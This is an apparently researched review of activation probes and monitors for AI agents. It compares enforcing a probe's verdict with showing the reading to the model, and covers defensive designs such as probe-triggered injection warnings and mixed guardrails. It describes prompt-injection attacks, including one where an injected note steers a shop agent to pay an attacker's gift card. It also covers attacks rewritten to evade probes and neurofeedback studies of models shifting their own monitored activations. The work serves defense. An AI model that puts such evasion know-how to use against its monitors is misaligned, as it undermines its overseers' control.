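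| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

AGRI stopped about as many attacks with the probe as without it, so the protection comes from the inserted passage. The probe helps by keeping the passage out of harmless tasks. On GPT-oss-20B, for instance, the agent completed 66.8% of harmless tasks with the probe and 56.0% when the passage was always inserted.

The wording of the passage also matters. SAFEPATH, an earlier method, starts every turn's reasoning with a general statement about safety, and 42.5% of attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded against it. With AGRI's more specific passage at every turn, 3.6% succeeded.

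The reminder is a harder baseline to beat because it is so simple. On Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, it stopped almost every attack and left the agent about as useful as AGRI did. AGRI did clearly better on the other four models. The usefulness figures come from only 97 different harmless tasks, each run three times, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

False alarms do less harm here than in a monitor that blocks actions, since the agent can consider the warning and carry on. This makes AGRI a better use for a probe that only detects exposure. But results on the harmless tasks may understate the harm for an agent that often reads text resembling an injection, because Kale and Vishwanath found that such probes tend to flag this text.

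Dong and colleagues also tested the probe against attacks that a language model had repeatedly rewritten until they fooled the agent. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. However, these attacks were selected for fooling the agent rather than for lowering the probe's score. In a second test, they added a sentence to the injection telling the model not to represent its awareness of the attack internally. The AUROC stayed at 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and fell to 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B. A more demanding test would use an attacker who can measure the probe's score and search for text that lowers it.

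### Stopping the model's reasoning

A probe can also trigger text that ends the model's reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as a school maths problem with one number removed. The right response is to abstain, by saying that the question cannot be answered or asking for the missing fact. The reasoning models typically detected the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued and often guessed.

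The probe-based method comes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. A linear probe estimates, at the end of each segment of reasoning, whether the question is unanswerable. Once the estimate passes a threshold, software cuts the reasoning short and adds an instruction to abstain and not to make unstated assumptions. Tsvilodub and her coauthors trained such a probe on 2,000 examples for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and tested it on 1,000 others.

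The method barely changed accuracy, which was 0.794 without the probe and 0.792 with it. With the probe, the model often declined questions that had an answer (an over-abstention rate of 0.333).

The comparison was demanding because the model's prompt already warned that information might be missing and told it to stop and abstain in that case. The probe therefore triggered an instruction the model already had. This may also explain why AGRI barely improved on the simple reminder for some models. A developer should compare any probe-triggered message with the same advice given to the model in advance, which takes almost no effort to try.

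The researchers' own method, which trains the model instead of interrupting it, reached 0.834. During training, each answer receives the reward

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · a − 0.5 · (n − k) / n

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12, the reward is 0.917. The model therefore learns to stop soon after it notices the gap, without a probe.

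The result gives some reason for caution about probe-triggered abstention, but it covers only one small model. The researchers also used the probe as a baseline for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it.

### Showing a score or offering the probe as a tool

In the designs above, the software turns the probe's reading into a sentence, so the model never receives the numerical score. Neurofeedback experiments give the model the score itself and leave the model to interpret it. If the probe is offered as a tool, the model also determines when to take a reading.

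The abstract of *PaaT*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares these options with enforcement. It says that agents cannot inspect their own internal state, so problems such as growing uncertainty or a reasoning loop may stay hidden until they lead to a harmful action. It places the possible designs on a spectrum from injection by the system to calls by the agent. The paper tests them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that take an agent several steps to carry out, and measures how often the agent complies.

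- When the agent could call the probe, it complied with fewer harmful requests.
- When the system inserted the same signal without being asked, compliance could rise.
- When the system enforced the probe's verdict, compliance fell by more than half in small models, which had the weakest safety training.

The second result is the most surprising because extra safety information made the agent less safe, and the abstract doesn't explain why. A model might take a low "refusal likelihood" as a sign that the request is acceptable, but a model that called the probe could draw the same conclusion. When or how the reading is presented may therefore matter more than the number.

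These results do not establish which design is best. The abstract gives no size for the first two effects, and its figure for enforcement applies only to small models. It also omits how each design affected harmless requests. A monitor that blocked half of all requests at random would also halve harmful compliance, but the product would be unusable because half of the harmless requests would be blocked too.

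Another weakness of a callable probe is that it does nothing unless the agent calls it at the right moment. The experiments with Probe&Prefill suggest that models don't do this reliably. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when it was told to consider whether it needed a tool before acting, because it described tool calls without making them. Those tools were calculators and databases, and a probe might be easier to use, but an agent could fail to call it in the same way.

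### Training a model to report its internal state

The last design removes the separate probe. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own computation, such as how uncertain they were about the next token at an earlier point in the conversation. Proprioception lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping uses the term for reports on internal states that an outsider can check against the model's computation, unlike introspective claims about feelings or intentions, which nobody can check this way.

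The questions fall into three groups. The first is about routing. In some models, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has to identify, for example, which expert ranked highest for the word "cat" in layer 17. The second group covers the model's next-token predictions and their entropy, a measure of how uncertain they are. The third uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see what the model would have predicted at that depth.

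#### Keeping the labels current

The correct answers change during training because each update alters the model's weights. The expert that handled "cat" before an update may not handle it afterward. If the training used old answers, the model could only learn to guess them from the text. Geiping therefore reads each answer from the same pass through the model that produces the training loss.

Even with current answers, the model can still guess from the text, because some words usually go to the same expert. To discourage this, the software keeps a table of the most common answer for each word and question, and gives a training example a tenth of the normal weight when the table's answer is correct. The same kind of table serves as a baseline in the results.

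Training has two stages. The model first learns to complete fixed answer templates, and then practises in conversations that it generates itself.

#### Accuracy of the reports

The table gives results after both stages for the main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts in each routed layer. The last column is for a single model trained on all twelve types of question, and the column before it is for models trained on one group each.

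| Quantity reported | Chance | Lookup table | Trained on one group | Trained on all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| Likeliest next token that did not follow | below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% | 54.6% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Probability given to the actual next token | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% | 32.5% |
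| Token predicted at a middle layer | below 0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Layer where the prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% | 34.2% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 4.8% |

The model learned some quantities well and others hardly at all. It named the right expert more than three times as often as the lookup table did, but it identified the layer where its prediction settled only about as well as the table or worse. A comparison with chance alone would make the layer result look like a success.

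The model could beat the lookup table by using subtler clues in the text rather than by reading its internal state, so one of Geiping's tests changes the routing while keeping the text the same. When Geiping forced the model to use different experts, its reports remained more accurate than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. A second test used near ties, where tiny rounding differences change which expert wins. The model usually named one of the two candidates but could only guess which had won. The reports therefore depend partly on the internal state but don't capture its finest details.

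#### Side effects and relevance to safety

The results do not clearly support the paper's claim that this training, if done correctly, leaves the model's abilities unharmed. The LFM model trained on all types of question lost 0.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school maths, but 8.0 points on the harder MATH-500. A version of Qwen3.6 trained on the next-token questions lost 29.6 points on GSM8K. Geiping attributes the larger losses to training settings that need more tuning.

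Reporting entropy did not make the model a better judge of its own answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 19.9 points before training on all types and 19.7 points after. Its rates of honesty and harmful compliance also changed little. There was no sign that the skill made the model's other statements about itself more reliable.

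None of the twelve question types concerns harm, deception or following injected instructions. Geiping chose neutral quantities with exact answers, while the correct answer for a misuse probe depends on how people labelled its training examples. A developer could try to train a model to report a misuse probe's score in the same way, but this study does not test whether the report would be accurate or whether the model would act on it.

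## Deciding who should receive the signal

An operator with a working probe has to choose between enforcing its verdict and showing the reading to the model. Enforcement stops harmless work whenever the probe raises a false alarm, but showing the reading has no effect if the model ignores it.

### The case for enforcement

An attacker who has manipulated a model may also have changed how it responds to warnings. If a system outside the model enforces the monitor's decision, the manipulated model cannot override it.

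*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, using written rules instead of a probe. In one example, a shop's agent reads an injected instruction and tries to charge the cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The rules require the customer's confirmation and a card that belongs to the customer's account. The software looks up both facts in trusted records, so an injected note claiming that the customer has agreed makes no difference. In customer-service tests with five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents made none.

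A probe estimates a probability instead of checking a fact, so it cannot offer that guarantee. Enforcement only ensures that a score above the threshold stops the action. A probe is also harder to isolate from the monitored model than a text classifier is, because its input always comes from that model. For its Claude Code text classifier, by contrast, Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from the input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that an action is safe.

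Enforcement also makes errors easier to measure and audit, because the same score always leads to the same action. With a visible reading, the error rates depend on the model too, which in effect becomes the second stage of a cascade. Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. After a warning, the model abandons 60% of the harmful actions and 20% of the harmless ones. If it would otherwise have carried out every action, then

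harmful actions missed = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%

harmless actions stopped = 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

Blocking every flagged action would have missed 10% of harmful actions and stopped 5% of harmless ones. The warning lets most of those harmless actions proceed, but it also lets through more than four times as many harmful ones as blocking would. A new model version or a different prompt could change the 60% and the 20%, so the operator would have to measure them again after each change.

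The remaining argument for enforcement is that the model gets no feedback on the monitor's reading of its activations, so it has no chance to learn to change that reading. Neurofeedback experiments test whether models can learn to do so when they are given this feedback.

### The case for letting the model respond

The model has the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps in its context. The probe for leaked secrets described earlier responded to many permitted disclosures as well as forbidden ones, but the agent's instructions stated which disclosures were allowed. An agent that sees the probe's warning can check it against those instructions.

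A model can also fix a problem instead of only stopping. In the shop example, the agent learns from the denial that the customer's confirmation is missing. It asks the customer to confirm, the customer does, and the software allows the new call.

Some signals require judgement. If a model is unsure of a date, it may only need to add a brief caveat in a chat about films, but it should look the date up for a legal document. A fixed threshold treats both conversations alike, while the model can consider what the answer is for.

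These advantages depend on the model using the information well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this by having a language model, by default the one that ran the agent, predict the risks of proposed actions. In the "informed" version, the agent could use the prediction or ignore it. In the "enforced" version, software checked every eligible action and returned the risky ones for revision. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on a benchmark of digital office work.

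| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, informed | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, informed | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

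Enforcement improved safety for all four agents, while information alone improved it for two and reduced it for the others. Enforcement also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without predictions, and it reduced task completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for Terra.

Results on a second benchmark of simulated household tasks showed no consistent pattern. Terra never consulted the prediction there, yet its rate of safe success was 22.0% in the informed version and 27.5% without predictions. The gap must come from chance or from the changed prompt, so differences of a few points on this benchmark are weak evidence that the predictions had an effect.

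The two versions in the office tests differed in more than who made the decision. The enforced version checked every eligible action, whereas agents in the informed version consulted the prediction only 25% to 47% of the time. When they did, they usually changed their action, but the change made it safer in at most 20% of the assessed cases. Some safety gains also persisted after Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. An agent may therefore benefit from a prompt to reconsider even when the warning is wrong, so an improvement does not prove that the reading caused it.

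### Can a model change its own reading?

In human neurofeedback, a person sees a live measure of their brain activity and tries to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers gave each model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on the model's average activation while processing it.

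The researchers computed the label by choosing a direction in activation space and measuring how far the average activation lay along it. One direction came from a linear probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The prompt did not name the direction, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

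The model then had one of three tasks:

- In the reporting task, it gave the label for a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it wrote a new sentence intended to produce a given label.
- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards a given label while processing it.

The models' reports became more accurate with more examples. They were best for the morality probe, and better for the early principal components than for the later ones. The models still did much worse than an ideal observer with access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can report or control only a small part of its internal activity.

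The models also shifted their readings in the requested direction, especially on the morality probe. The shift was much larger when the models wrote the sentence than when the researchers supplied it, and generally larger in bigger models and later layers. But if a model writes a kind sentence and gets a "moral" reading, the probe isn't wrong. The supplied sentences are the more relevant test for an activation monitor, because the reading changes while the text stays the same.

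*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) argues that neither control task shows that a model can use its internal states. If all the sentences labelled 1 describe kindness, anyone who reads the prompt can guess the target. Even when the researchers supply the final sentence, the model may already be preparing a kind sentence of its own, which could affect its activations. A stricter test needs a target that a reader cannot infer from the conversation.

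In one experiment, models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it, without learning what it measured. In the first set of sessions, a high output from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth earned a high score. In the second set, a high output earned a low score, and in the third, the scores were random. A model that can control its activations should raise the probe's output in the first set and lower it in the second.

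For sentiment, at the middle layer, the probe's output rose in all three sets, which means that much of the change was unrelated to the feedback. The researchers compared the first two sets at the final turn in 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. The measure was the probe's output in half of these and the model's own judgement of the sentence in the other half. In 45 of the 120, the difference was statistically significant in the direction that control would produce. The significant results were concentrated in sentiment (24 of 40) and in one model, Qwen3-8B (19 of 30). Even these effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output.

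Aoki and colleagues conclude that control was unreliable in their four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They note that failing the test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability, and that a more capable model might pass. In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues found small but consistent control effects in three of ten open-weight models (*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*).

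Showing a model the readings gives it feedback, which is a reason for caution, but so far a weaker one than the risk that the model ignores or misuses them. The experiments also gave models many labelled examples or scores, while a warning before a single action gives much less feedback. A careful operator can keep the readings that matter most for safety out of the context and show the model only the others.

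### Three cases

The choice is clearer for a specific use, so the table applies the same five questions to weapons-related requests in a public chatbot, doubt about a factual answer, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed step.

| Question | Weapons-related request | Doubtful factual answer | Repeated failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might be acting badly? | The user, who may have manipulated the model | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, but an injection may be steering the agent |
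| What does a miss cost? | Possibly many lives | A wrong answer, serious if someone relies on it | Wasted computation, or a duplicate payment |
| What does a false alarm cost? | One unanswered question | A needless search or caveat | A successful run interrupted |
| Can the model repair the problem? | Not after it has given the answer | Often, by searching or asking | Sometimes, if it learns why the step failed |
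| When must the decision come? | Before harmful text appears | Before the reply reaches the user | Before the next action |

#### Weapons-related requests

Enforcement is the better choice here. The model could ask why the user wants the information, but it usually has no way to verify the answer. A legitimate researcher and an attacker can give the same explanation, so the model's access to the conversation helps less than usual. Enforcement mainly harms researchers whose harmless questions the system blocks. The operator can reduce this harm with a second classifier or a visible switch to a less capable model, and neither requires showing the monitored model the score.

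#### Doubt about a fact

Blocking is a poor response to uncertainty because it withholds correct answers too. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and a probe flags 80 of the correct answers and 140 of the wrong ones. If software blocks all 220, users get 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. If the model instead runs a search for each flagged question, and the searches fix 100 of the 140 errors without making any correct answer wrong, users get 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

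For general knowledge, searching is better than blocking because it gives users 180 more correct answers. It also lets through 40 more wrong answers, so an operator might prefer blocking for drug doses. Letting the model respond is therefore a sensible default, with stricter rules for subjects where errors are dangerous.

Probe&Prefill, which writes a suggestion into the reply, shows that a probe can guide decisions such as whether to search with little loss of accuracy. But in the abstention experiment with unanswerable questions, this gave no benefit over advice already in the prompt, so it makes sense to try the prompt first. If the model tends to ignore the probe's reading, the software can run the search itself and add the results to the context, so that the model doesn't have to interpret a score.

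#### An agent repeating failed steps

A simple counter can detect exact repeats of a failed call, so a probe would be more useful if it gave an earlier warning. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that activations can flag likely wrong tool choices before the call runs, which would leave time to choose another tool.

Telling the agent why a step failed can help. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, close to the 72.7% of unguarded agents. It improved for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once per version, so chance could explain some of the differences between models.

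A system need not let the agent decide whether to continue. *EviACT* (2026) compares two ways of using checks in a system that repairs software. The advisory version shows the agent the results, and the enforced version also prevents it from moving on until the checks pass. On 300 coding problems, the enforced version solved 81.0% and the advisory version 72.7%, a gain of 8.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 11.1). The enforced version also cost less than a third as much per problem.

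Those checks are more reliable than a typical failure probe because they test facts, such as whether the code compiles. An uncertain prediction of failure is a weaker reason to interrupt, since earlier experiments show that interruptions can ruin runs that would have succeeded. The operator can send the agent an uncertain prediction as advice and enforce a limit on repeated failures. Actions such as payments need a stricter rule. Sankar and colleagues built software that records an approved payment before sending it, so the agent cannot repeat the payment while its outcome is unknown.

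### Combining enforced limits with readable signals

The three cases suggest a mixed design that enforces limits on severe harms and leaves other problems to the model. It could work as follows:

1. The operator lists the severe harms, such as help with weapons or sending private data outside the company. Software blocks these whenever the monitor flags them, whatever the model replies.
2. For repairable problems, the software returns a reason to the model, which can revise its plan. The monitor then checks the revised action.
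3. For uncertain signals, such as doubt about a fact, the model sees a short message and can decide how to respond.
4. After a fixed number of failed revisions, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

The operator should use one set of probes to enforce limits and another to produce the signals the model sees, so that the model gets no direct feedback on the readings that trigger a block.

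Several guardrails for agents already combine some of these steps, but their monitors judge the agent's context or plans instead of its activations. The framework in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reads each plan and lets the agent proceed, sends feedback for a revision, or directs it to refuse. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, returns a blocked action with a brief reason and allows a fixed number of retries. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the software permanently blocks a call once the retries run out and sends a person the full history.

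Claude Code's auto mode is the closest deployed example. A component that Anthropic calls a probe scans the web pages, files and tool results that the agent reads. If any of this content looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to the agent's context. The text classifier described earlier can separately block the agent's actions. When it does, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

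The design resembles the four steps above, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the injection probe reads activations, and the classifier that enforces the limits reads only text. The design is therefore evidence that the arrangement is practical, but not that it works with activation probes.

The published tests of auto mode also provide little evidence about the value of combining the parts. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode's safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the mixed design had almost nothing left to prevent. A separate test with synthetic attacks measured only the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

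None of these studies uses the same activation probes to compare a mixed design with enforcement alone and with visible readings alone. A direct test would give all three versions the same tasks and thresholds, include a version without a monitor, and measure the harm prevented and the harmless work completed. It should also show some agents random readings, to separate the effect of the probe's information from the effect of being prompted to reconsider.
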